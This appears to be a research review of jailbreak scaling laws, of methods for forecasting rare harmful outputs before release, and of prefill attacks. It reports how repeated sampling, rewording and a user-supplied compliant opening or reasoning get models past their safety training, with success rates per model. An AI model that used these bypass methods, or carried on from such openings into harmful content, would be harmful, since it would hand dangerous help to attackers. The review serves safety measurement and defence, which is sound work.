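SABER was tested on the 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, it predicted ASR@1,000 with a mean absolute error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline that puts k/n into the formula for each request. The paper's introduction gives SABER's error as 1.25 points, but the abstract gives 1.66, which matches the average of the twelve errors in the results table.

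SABER's average error understates its error on the difficult cases. In six of the twelve combinations, the true ASR@1,000 was above 97%, so close to the 100% ceiling that large errors were unlikely. In the other six, SABER's mean error was 2.5 points, and the largest was 6.1. Nine of the twelve predictions were too low and two were too high. The forecasts from 2024 erred in the same direction. If the unbroken share followed a fixed power law, errors in both directions would be more likely.

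SABER can also estimate how many attempts are needed to reach a given ASR. In one case it predicted that 466 attempts would reach 95%, and the measured number was 484. Ranking attacks by a single attempt can mislead. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a higher ASR@1 than another but a lower ASR at 15 attempts.

### The case against a fixed power law

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that no fixed exponent exists. His model borrows from the physics of particles that cross an energy barrier. The probability that one answer to one wording of a request is harmful is

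p = exp(−A − h/T), with a maximum of 1

Here A is a barrier set by the request, and it doesn't depend on temperature. The second barrier, h, varies randomly with the wording and is easier to cross at higher temperatures. Biroli assumes that A is normally distributed across requests and that h is exponentially distributed for each request, with a typical size that differs between requests. Five numbers then describe a model under a given kind of variation: two means, two spreads and a correlation.

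Each request's p, averaged over wordings, is approximately log-normally distributed across the test set, meaning that log p follows a bell curve. A log-normal distribution has fewer extremely small values than any power-law tail. The share of requests still unbroken after N samples therefore falls more steeply on a log-log plot as N grows, and the local exponent (the steepness of the curve at a given N) rises roughly with log N.

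Biroli tested this on two Qwen2.5 models with 400 AdvBench requests. For each request, he collected 300 answers to each of 100 variations and one answer to each of 10,000 others. Most variations added random noise to the numbers that represent the request inside the model. A smaller test with character changes supported the same form. For the 7-billion-parameter model, with Granite Guardian as the judge, the local exponent, which measures how quickly the share of unbroken requests falls as attempts increase, was 0.49 at 100 attempts, 0.74 at 1,000 and 0.89 at 3,000. These exponents imply that the unbroken share shrinks roughly tenfold between 100 and 3,000 attempts, compared with about fivefold if the exponent had stayed at 0.49.

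A rising exponent isn't enough to rule out SABER, because a Beta distribution also produces one until N is well above β. The extrapolations are a better test. Biroli fitted all three laws on up to 100 variations and used them to predict the unbroken share at up to 10,000 variations. The table converts his average logarithmic errors into factors, so 2.0 means the prediction was typically twice or half the true share.

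| Model and judge | Barrier model | Beta distribution | Fixed power law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Granite | 1.2 | 1.6 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 1.04 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, both judges agree | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Granite | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HarmBench | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, both judges agree | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The barrier model does best in every row, but the comparison slightly favors it. It was fitted to 30,000 answers per request (300 for each of the 100 variations), which is more than the 10,000 answers it then predicted. SABER's own test used 100. The comparison also used a plain Beta fit, and Feng and colleagues usually got better results by starting from the measured ASR@n.

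The two papers also measure error differently, which makes their results look more opposed than they are. In one of SABER's tests, the predicted ASR was 96.4% and the true ASR was 98.7%. The error was 2.3 points, but the predicted share of unbroken requests was 2.7 times the true share. The Beta distribution may be good enough for a tester who wants to know ASR to within a few points, but it is less suitable for studying the last few unbroken requests.

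### Rewriting a request or repeating it

The barrier model also separates N, the number of wordings, from M, the number of answers to each. Suppose half of the possible wordings of a request produce a harmful answer 20% of the time (p = 0.2) and the other half never do. Sampling one answer to each of ten random wordings has a 65% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. Sampling ten answers to a single random wording has only a 45% chance, because there is a 50% chance that the wording never produces one.

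Biroli proves in general that new wordings are at least as effective as repeats for the same total number of answers. In his model, repeats are about as effective as new wordings until M approaches e^A, which is about six for an average request to Qwen2.5-3B, and less effective beyond that. This agrees with the weak results for plain resampling in 2024. It also makes a count of 10,000 attempts ambiguous, so a test report should give both the number of wordings and the number of answers sampled per wording.

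### What temperature does to repeated attempts

If p is known at temperature 1, the barrier model gives it at another temperature T for the same wording:

p(T) = e^(−A(1 − 1/T)) p(1)^(1/T)

Without A, this would be the simple rule of raising p to the power 1/T. The table compares the results with and without A for a wording with p = 1% at T = 1, using A = 1.81, the average Biroli found for Qwen2.5-3B.

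| T | p, simple rule | ASR@100, simple rule | p, barrier model | ASR@100, barrier model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 1% | 0.06% | 6% |
| 1 | 1% | 63% | 1% | 63% |
| 1.5 | 4.6% | 99% | 2.5% | 92% |

Raising or lowering the temperature has a smaller effect in the barrier model than in the simple rule. This is plausible because software applies temperature one token at a time, which usually has a weaker effect than rescaling the probabilities of whole answers. Biroli checked the prediction on Qwen2.5-3B with 100 requests at four temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5. The barrier model's error was between 3.7 and 7.5 times smaller than the simple rule's.

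The formula can't hold at every temperature, though. As T approaches 0, it sends p to zero for every wording, but Hughes and colleagues found that varied requests often succeed at temperature 0. A changed wording can evidently make a harmful answer the most likely one, and greedy decoding then produces it every time. The formula also never lets p fall as temperature rises, although p does fall for requests that a model normally answers. The barrier model therefore works best at moderate temperatures, for requests that a language model usually refuses.

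### Does the curve turn exponential?

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report a third pattern. When they sampled AdvBench requests repeatedly without any attack text, the unbroken share fell as a power law. When they added text optimized to defeat refusals, it fell exponentially for models such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2. They describe both cases with one formula:

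unbroken share ≈ constant × N^(−ν) e^(−μN)

The value of μ depends on the safest requests. If some requests come arbitrarily close to never failing, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If every request has a p of at least some minimum, μ is −log(1 − minimum) and the exponential eventually dominates. For Llama-3.2-3B under attack, the minimum was about 10%, so a request with that p has less than a 0.003% chance of remaining unbroken after 100 attempts.

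Halder and colleagues also derive the two patterns from a model of spin glasses, which are disordered magnets. In this model, attack text acts like a magnetic field that pulls answers toward an unsafe group. The formula depends only on the assumption about the safest requests, so it could be right even if the analogy with magnets is poor.

Biroli offers a simpler explanation. Every finite test set has a hardest request. Once the model has complied with all the others, the average depends on that one request, and the chance that the model has still not complied with it falls exponentially as sampling continues. Since the softmax gives every answer a nonzero probability, any finite test set will show this turn to exponential decline with enough sampling. In his data for Qwen2.5-3B, the turn came later in larger random subsets of the requests, as this explanation predicts.

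The judge also affects when the turn to an exponential comes. With Granite as the judge, Biroli puts it at about 110 attempts for the full 400 requests. With the stricter HarmBench classifier, it comes at about 20,000 attempts for the same requests, according to the fitted model. A judge's false positives give every request a minimum apparent p, which is enough to create an exponential.

This may not apply to the experiments of Halder and colleagues, because Biroli says his model doesn't cover optimized attack texts like theirs. A strong attack could plausibly give every request of a certain kind a substantial p. Both explanations may be right, but for different types of attack.

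### Which data would decide

The explanations make different predictions about two things that a larger experiment could measure:

| Explanation | Local exponent as N grows | Exponential turn with more requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed power law | stays the same | comes later |
| Beta distribution (SABER) | levels off at α once N is far above β | comes later |
| Barrier model | keeps rising, roughly with log N | comes later |
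| Minimum p under strong attack | rises in proportion to N | stays in place |

The experiment would need thousands of requests instead of 159 or 400. With 400, one request is 0.25% of the set, so once the unbroken share falls to about that level, the curve mostly reflects the few hardest requests and no longer shows how p is distributed. The experiment would also need well over 10,000 attempts on the hardest requests, because a Beta and a log-normal distribution can look alike until N is large. People would have to check the flagged answers to those requests, because false positives there distort the curve most. For a fair comparison, each method would also need the same number of answers to fit.

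Most existing data comes from altered requests, so the effect of sampling alone is less certain. Separate runs should repeat identical requests at several temperatures, including 0. At any fixed temperature above 0, the chance of getting at least one harmful response in N samples of the same request should be 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that a single sample is harmful. The only open question would be how p varies between requests.

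## How can failures too rare to appear in a test be estimated?

The curves for repeated sampling are based on tests in which some answers were harmful. But a developer may find no harmful answers when testing a model before release and still see failures once it has millions of users.

### What a clean test rules out

If a model fails at a rate of p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent samples is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n samples with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, or about 1% for 300 samples.

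A failure with a one-in-a-million probability per query has about a 63% chance of occurring at least once in a million queries. A test of 1,000 samples would miss it 99.9% of the time, and ruling out a failure rate that high with 95% confidence would take about three million samples without a failure.

The bound applies only to the kind of sample in the test. Sampling one answer to each of 300 requests bounds the average failure rate for such requests at those settings. If all 300 answers are to the same request, the bound applies only to that request.

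### From pass or fail to a score

Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic try to get more information out of a clean test. In Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, the starting point is each request's elicitation probability, p. Two requests that the model refuses look the same in a pass-or-fail test, but one may have a p of 1 in 1,000 and the other 1 in a billion. The paper uses three proxies for p:

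- The probability of one fixed sentence that contains the dangerous information. A single pass through the model gives this number, but it misses every other wording of the same information.
- The probability of a key word in that sentence, given the request and the sentence up to that word. This is just as cheap and usually higher, but it assumes a user who can supply the start of the answer.
- The share of sampled answers that contain the key word anywhere. This comes closest to what a developer wants to know, and it costs far more.

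The forecast then takes four steps. The tester converts each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. It is −2.63 for one in a million, −1.53 for 1% and 0.37 for 50%. Next, the tester ranks the scores and estimates S, the share of requests that score higher than a given value. The third step fits a straight line to the ten highest scores by least squares:

log S = aψ + b

Finally, the tester extends the line to the score that one request in n exceeds, which means setting S to 1/n:

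ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

and converts that score back into a probability. (The paper prints a minus sign before b in the last formula, but its own previous line implies a plus.)

On this scale, a straight line means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. In the example below, which uses two measured points instead of the ten, it shrinks by a third.

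| Highest p expected among | p | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 requests | 1 in a billion | measured |
| 1,000 requests | 1 in a million | measured |
| 10,000 requests | 1 in 10,000 | forecast |
| 100,000 requests | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 requests | 1 in 60 | forecast |

A test with one answer to each of the first 1,000 requests would almost certainly be clean.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives some reason to expect a straight line. The maxima of many distributions approach one of three standard forms, and one of these, the Gumbel form, has a tail that is straight on this scale. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel form by analogy with the way a model's loss falls during training, so the main evidence for the method is how well it predicts.

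### Three measures of deployment risk

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities for a deployment with n requests:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n requests.
- Behavior frequency is the share of requests whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each request once, or 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n).

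Worst-query risk, behavior frequency and aggregate risk can differ greatly. If each of a million requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the failure, the worst-query risk is one in a million and the behavior frequency is zero at any ordinary threshold, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments covered information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological topics. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 requests for each. The researchers made forecasts from test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared these forecasts with simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 requests. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base version of each.

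The baseline fits a normal curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. Jones and colleagues call it log-normal because it treats −log p as log-normal. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the estimate is off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through top ten | Log-normal baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
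| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 requests | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For worst-query risk, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If the average error of 1.7 powers of ten covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Increasing the test set from 100 to 1,000 requests cut the average error by 0.68.

Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The line underestimated worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

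Most of these results use the proxies that take little compute. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests and counted the answers that contained the key word. The average error for worst-query risk was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. This is encouraging, although an answer can contain the key word and still be useless.

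### Where the forecast can fail

The method assumes that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover users who adapt their requests to the model's refusals, as a determined attacker would. The line also depends on only ten scores, so a few unusual requests can change its slope. The largest deployments in the experiments were at most about a thousand times the size of the test set, while a popular service may receive billions of queries.

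Realistic test requests would help with the first problem. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI take de-identified conversations with an earlier model and have the new model write the next response, as they describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. This makes the requests more representative, but the method still relies on counting failures, so it can't estimate the rates of very rare ones.

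The straight-line forecast did worse in an outside test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied it to real user prompts labeled toxic in the WildChat dataset, with the elicitation probability defined as the chance that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast for Qwen3-0.6B was 1.8 powers of ten too low.

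Their analysis also suggests why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates. The usual way of assigning rarities to the top ten scores makes the fitted line slightly too steep on average, which pushes the forecast up. A rare kind of request has the opposite effect. If 1 in 10,000 requests is especially dangerous, a test set of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. The line is then fitted only to ordinary requests, and no method based only on those can reliably predict how the model will handle the dangerous ones.

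Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst scores follow the line. For a developer who is only measuring a model, a low forecast is weak evidence of safety unless the test set includes the rare kinds of request.

### Making rare failures common, then correcting for it

A tester can sometimes avoid extrapolation by using importance sampling, which means sampling from an altered distribution where failures are common and then reweighting the results. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request once in 10,000 answers, and an altered copy complies half the time. Each harmful answer from the copy gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If the tester samples 500 answers from the copy, about 250 would be harmful, and their total weight divided by 500 is 0.0001, the original model's rate. With 500 answers from the original model, the tester would see no harmful ones 95%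 of the time. In practice, each answer has its own weight, which is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use this method to measure elicitation probabilities. They make the unsafe copy by partly removing the direction associated with refusal from the model's activations. The copy can also write just the first few tokens, with the original model writing the rest, which keeps the two distributions close. Their estimates generally matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

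To measure how much a single answer misses, they first gave five models 313 plain harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark and compared one greedy answer with 10,000 samples at temperature 1.0. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful answer.

| Model | Greedy | 10,000 samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
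| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Errors by the judge could account for part of the increase. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 safe answers, 63% of requests with only safe answers would get at least one flag. Olmo's 17.9% suggests a much lower error rate, at least for that model's answers.

The method's accuracy is also uncertain for the smallest probabilities. Angell and colleagues compared its estimates with 10,000 plain samples and left out requests for which those samples contained no harmful answer. But they report estimates as low as 5 in a trillion, which no feasible amount of plain sampling could confirm.

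The researchers had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request, and some changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. With 100 plain samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 11% of a subset of the original requests and 61% of their worst paraphrases. A tiny probability for one wording therefore gives little assurance about other wordings of the same request.

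Angell and colleagues also used 30% of the paraphrases to predict worst-query risk on unseen requests, with good results. This test was easier than the one Jones and colleagues used, because the unseen set was only 2.3 times as large as the sample and the random split would usually put paraphrases of the same request in both sets.

### Rare inputs instead of rare answers

An elicitation probability describes the randomness in a model's answers to one request. Low-probability estimation also covers randomness in the input. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines it as estimating how often inputs from a given distribution produce a certain kind of output when the rate is too low to measure by ordinary sampling.

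One study tested estimation methods on a simple case in which small models with one, two or four layers read random strings of tokens at temperature 0. The methods estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice. The true rates, measured with about 4.3 billion samples, were between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that favor the target token, did best. The alternative, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to the model's internal activations or logits on ordinary inputs and calculates the rare probability from it. The better version of this method splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent, so n samples give n² combinations.

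Wu and Hilton still see promise in extrapolation because it doesn't need to find an input that triggers the failure. For a model that computes a cryptographic hash, finding an input that produces a given output is practically impossible, but estimating that output's probability is easy. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that the search often finds nothing for the rarest targets, which makes the estimate zero, and that extrapolation mostly overestimates because uncorrelated activations can still depend on each other.

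*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs only the model's answers. It estimates the probability of a rare event through a series of less rare ones. If 10% of prompts pass a first severity threshold, 10% of those pass a second, and so on, the chance of passing the sixth is one in a million. The tests, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, measured excessively long or repetitive answers to artificially generated prompts. The researchers warn that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often the behavior occurs in deployment. The tests also do not show how well the method would work for refusals.

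### Do the forecasts survive a change of temperature?

No published study appears to have tested whether a forecast made at one temperature or truncation setting predicts failures at another. Jones and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 1, as did Angell and colleagues. Wu and Hilton used greedy decoding, as did Eshra and colleagues. Jones and colleagues did run one experiment across system prompts. From a sample of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability, among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose a power-seeking or similar action in a multiple-choice question. Their forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline.

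A forecast would carry over easily to a new temperature if temperature T raised every p to the power 1/T. This would divide −log p by T and add log T to every score, which would shift the line without changing its slope. But that rule overstates the effect of temperature on whole answers, and in Biroli's barrier model the shift also depends on the request. The ranking of the riskiest requests could then change, which could change the slope.

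Truncation is harder to account for. If top-p or top-k removes any token of the fixed sentence, the sentence's probability becomes zero and its score becomes minus infinity. The model might still give the same information in other words, so the fixed-sentence proxy could miss a real risk. There might also be too few requests with finite scores to fit a line.

A developer with the full logits could check much of this with little compute, because one pass over the fixed sentence is enough to calculate its probability at every temperature and cutoff. For the more realistic proxy based on sampled answers, the developer would need new samples or new importance weights for each setting.

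## What happens when the user writes the start of the model's answer?

Prefilling means supplying the first words of the model's answer, which the model then continues. A developer who needs structured data can prefill an opening bracket so that the model skips the introduction. *PSRT* (2025) saves time by prefilling the reasoning of a guard model, which checks other models' answers for harm, so that the guard model doesn't have to write it.

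A user can also start the model's answer with an agreement to a harmful request. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do this, and so can customers of some APIs.

### Making an unlikely opening certain

Suppose a safety-trained model has a 0.0001 chance of starting its answer with a certain compliant opening, and that this opening leads to a harmful answer 80% of the time. The chance that sampling produces both is

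P(opening) × P(harmful answer | opening) = 0.0001 × 0.8 = 0.00008

or 8 in 100,000. A user who supplies the opening sets the first factor to 1 and leaves the second as it was, so the model gives a harmful answer 80% of the time. Reaching the same 80% along this path by repeated sampling would take about 20,000 attempts.

The second factor stays the same, because the model computes each token from the text so far, whoever wrote it. The shallow safety training that Qi and colleagues describe therefore offers little protection once the user has written the opening.

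Prefilling can also reverse the effect of temperature. In the table, the opening and the continuation are each a single choice between two options, as in the earlier two-token example.

| T | Harmful answer by this path, no prefilling | Harmful answer, opening supplied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | about 1 in 106 million | 94% |
| 1 | 1 in 12,500 | 80% |
| 2 | 1 in 150 | 67% |

A low temperature normally makes the model refuse more consistently. But after a compliant opening from the user, the most likely continuation is the harmful one, and a low temperature makes the model produce it more consistently. Top-p truncation at 0.95 would stop the model from sampling this opening itself, but it can't remove words the user has already written.

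### The first experiments

*Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks* (Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2023) tested prefilling on Llama 2 and Vicuna chat models with 485 AdvBench requests. A base model wrote each opening in about one second. Without an opening, Llama 2 7B gave no harmful answers, according to the classifier Llama Guard. With an opening that agreed and started on the requested content, it gave harmful answers to 66.2% of the requests. Llama 2 13B reached 51.1% with this kind of opening and 22.9% with one that only agreed. For Vicuna, the extra words made almost no difference, because simple agreement already worked on about 85% of requests.

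One of the researchers also labeled the answers of Llama 2 7B by hand and judged 90.9% of them harmful. Llama Guard had missed about a third of these, which Vega and colleagues attribute to apologies and warnings mixed in with the harmful text. The researcher counted an answer as harmful if it contained a substantial amount of harmful content, whatever its quality. Vega and colleagues observed that some successful answers were very general or possibly wrong, and that getting a high-quality harmful answer seemed much harder than getting the model to comply.

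### The 2026 study of open-weight models

The largest study of prefilling is *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026), from the non-profit research institute FAR.AI. It covers 50 models from six providers. The researchers tried 23 types of opening, including simple agreement, invented citations, imitations of system messages and scrambled text. They used five versions of each, or 115 attempts per request. The main test set, ClearHarm, has 179 unambiguously harmful requests and focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

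Two judge models evaluated each answer without the supplied opening. GPT-OSS-Safeguard rated how much the answer would help someone carry out the harmful request, from 0 to 5, and Qwen3Guard labeled it harmful or harmless. An answer counted as a success only if GPT-OSS-Safeguard rated it at least 4 and Qwen3Guard labeled it harmful.

For comparison, Struppek and colleagues also sent every request 115 times without an opening, so the difference between the first two columns below doesn't come from extra attempts. The last column includes only the five versions of the type of opening that worked best on each model.

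| Model | No opening, 115 attempts | All openings, 115 attempts | Best type, 5 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 93.3% | 98.3% | 93.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 67.0% | 97.2% | 91.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.0% | 96.6% | 88.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 671B | 83.2% | 99.4% | 96.1% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16.2% | 96.1% | 73.7% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 8.9% | 100% | 91.6% |
| Qwen3-2507 Instruct 235B | 0.6% | 96.6% | 87.7% |
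| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 7.3% | 97.2% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 75.4% | 32.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, opening in the reasoning | 0.6% | 25.1% | 17.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning skipped | 29.6% | 100% | 90.5% |

Qwen3-2507 is the clearest case in the table. It gave a harmful answer to one of the 179 requests in 115 attempts at each, and to 173 of them when the user wrote the opening of its answer. Only Qwen3-Next Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B show much resistance, and GPT-OSS-120B resists only if the opening is placed in its reasoning.

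The plain figures for Llama look surprisingly high. The study reports that Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 80.5% of the StrongREJECT requests within 115 plain attempts, while Angell and colleagues needed 10,000 samples per request to reach 74.0% with the same model and benchmark. Different judges, chat templates or sampling settings might explain the difference. If the plain figures are too high, the table understates how much prefilling adds for Llama.

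### Larger models are no safer against prefilling

Larger models often give fewer harmful answers to plain requests. With reasoning turned off, Qwen3 0.6B gave a harmful answer to 64.2% of the StrongREJECT requests within 115 plain attempts, while the 32-billion-parameter version did so for 2.9%. With openings, the rates rose to 88.8% for the smaller model and 95.2% for the larger one. The Llama 3 instruction models, which range from 1 to 405 billion parameters, all reached 97 to 98% on ClearHarm with openings.

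In the Qwen3-2507 Thinking series, the success rate of attacks that supply the opening of the answer rose with model size, from 69.8% at 4 billion parameters to 77.7% at 30 billion and 84.4% at 235 billion. Larger models may write more detailed answers once they comply, so more of those answers would pass the helpfulness threshold.

### The content of the opening matters

Across six recent models, an opening that agreed in generic terms succeeded on an average of 19.6% of requests, while one that agreed and named the topic succeeded on 47.1%. The three most successful types of opening reached 67 to 74%, so a test that uses only one generic agreement would miss most of the weakness. Scrambled or reversed openings mostly failed.

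As a control, *Prefill-level Jailbreak* (2025) placed irrelevant text in the answer field. This succeeded on only 1.2 to 7.9% of requests, depending on the model. The supplied words evidently have to point toward compliance, not just interrupt the usual start of a refusal.

### Why the model carries on

A model that continues a harmful answer may still have recognized the request as harmful. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, trained a classifier on activations at the last token of the prompt. For harmful requests that Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with because of a prefilled compliant opening, the classifier's average harm score was 0.975, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests. The opening could not have affected this score, because the model computes these activations before it processes the opening. But the high score rules out the explanation that the model complied only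 with requests it had failed to recognize as harmful.

Kwon then added the "harm" direction back into the activations at different points in the answer to see where this restored refusal. Adding it throughout the answer restored refusal on 41% of requests, and adding it only in the first half restored it on 42%. Adding it only in the second half restored refusal on 6%, even at double strength, and adding it only at the first position restored it on 9%. Random directions of the same size restored refusal on about 14% on average, so some of the 42% comes from disturbing the model rather than from the harm signal. The results still place the decision to refuse in an early stretch of the answer that is longer than one token.

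In another test, Kwon examined whether the opening suppresses something specific to safety, using a base model, which had no trained refusal to suppress. When Kwon blocked the early part of the answer from attending to the opening, the share of harmful continuations fell from 64% to 25%. Blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. Kwon concludes that the opening works mainly through the model's ordinary tendency to continue a text the way it began.

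These causal tests used small models, but the basic effect also appeared in larger ones. Refusals fell from 98% to 24% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 15% in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3.

*J-Anchor* (2026) tracked signals of harmfulness and refusal across the supplied text. The refusal signal faded much faster than the harmfulness signal, and it recovered more strongly in attacks that failed. Restoring the refusal signal during generation substantially reduced attack success on four models.

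Prefilling doesn't affect a monitor that reads only the request, but the monitor is still limited by how accurately it classifies ordinary requests. Kwon's classifier gave harmful requests from AdvBench an average score of 0.97, but gave differently worded harmful requests from another test set an average of only 0.49.

### Prefilling the reasoning or the answer

Reasoning models write intermediate reasoning before their final answer, and services often hide this reasoning from the user. An attacker can supply text in the reasoning, the answer, or both, and the model can change course between the two.

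Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026), in *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*, sent 100 AdvBench requests to three models through their official APIs. To separate the effects of prefilling the reasoning and prefilling the answer, they supplied harmful reasoning, an opening for the answer, or both. They used DeepSeek V4 Flash to judge only the text the models added. One researcher re-scored 100 of DeepSeek's labels by hand and agreed with 92.

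| Supplied text | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | about 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Reasoning only | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Generic opening | 78% | 19% | 1% |
| Opening specific to the request | 83% | 56% | 1% |

Supplying harmful reasoning alone had almost no effect, but adding it to a supplied opening raised attack success further, to as much as 99% for some models. Brůna and colleagues explain the first result by the probabilities at the point where the supplied text ends. With only the reasoning supplied, the model still generates the first words of its answer and can start with a refusal, as expected from the shallow pattern of safety training.

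Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted these openings throughout the test, so a model can withstand them even when the API accepts them. Anthropic lists susceptibility to prefilling among its evaluations of this model. Brůna and colleagues also cite Wang and colleagues, who found that recent Claude models sometimes detect that someone has altered their earlier text. If so, the second factor in the calculation above can change after all, because the model responds differently to an opening that doesn't resemble its own writing. However, the test tried only a few kinds of opening, and the FAR.AI study shows how much an attack's success depends on the kind.

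In that study, most of the successes for reasoning models came from openings placed in the reasoning. The two studies' results appear to conflict because they use different criteria for success. Struppek and colleagues counted harmful text anywhere in the output, including the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, the Qwen3 models, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2-Thinking typically wrote the harmful content in their reasoning, then often refused in the final answer.

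A model can produce harmful reasoning before a refusal even without prefilling. In an example from *TRACE* (2026), Qwen3-8B worked out in its reasoning detailed strategies for evading a drug test, then declined to provide them. Whether that counts as a failure depends on who can read the reasoning. Users of an open-weight model can, so counting it makes sense there, but a service that hides the reasoning shows users only the final answer.

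GPT-OSS behaved differently. When the opening was in its reasoning, the model usually explained why the request was disallowed and then refused. When Struppek and colleagues made the model skip its reasoning and put the opening in the final answer, the attack success rate rose to 100% for the larger model. An opening that imitated GPT-OSS's usual safety reasoning worked on 92.2% of requests, even without skipping the reasoning. The model's resistance therefore depended on writing its own safety analysis.

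### Can a model recover midway?

In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had reasoning models continue from the first 200 words of another model's reasoning. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged the models' final answers to the StrongREJECT requests to be safe. The first five models are versions of Qwen and Llama that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its R1 model.

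| Model | Own reasoning | Start from the least safe model | Start from the safest DeepSeek version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 1.5B (least safe) | 14.0% | 13.3% | 51.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 35.9% | 20.8% | 63.6% |
| Llama 8B | 57.8% | 45.1% | 71.2% |
| Qwen 14B | 67.8% | 47.6% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 32B (safest) | 72.2% | 35.1% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 95.2% | 76.7% | 84.4% |

The models often followed the reasoning they were given. Qwen 32B gave fewer than half as many safe answers when it started from the weakest model's reasoning, and the weakest model became far safer when it started from safer reasoning. Qwen3-4B became less safe even with reasoning from the safest DeepSeek version, plausibly because that version was less safe than Qwen3-4B.

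These results seem to conflict with the finding that harmful reasoning alone had no effect. Much of the difference probably comes from the models. Peng and colleagues chose reasoning models known for limited safety training, while the three commercial models refused almost every plain request. The inserted text also differed. The 200 words broke off partway, leaving the model to continue the reasoning.

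Recovery is harder when the harmful direction is disguised. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models with reasoning that gradually plays down the seriousness of a request. Two of the DeepSeek versions, Qwen 7B and Llama 8B, scored zero before any added safety training. Training on their own unsafe reasoning raised Qwen's score to 23.5 and Llama's to 37.

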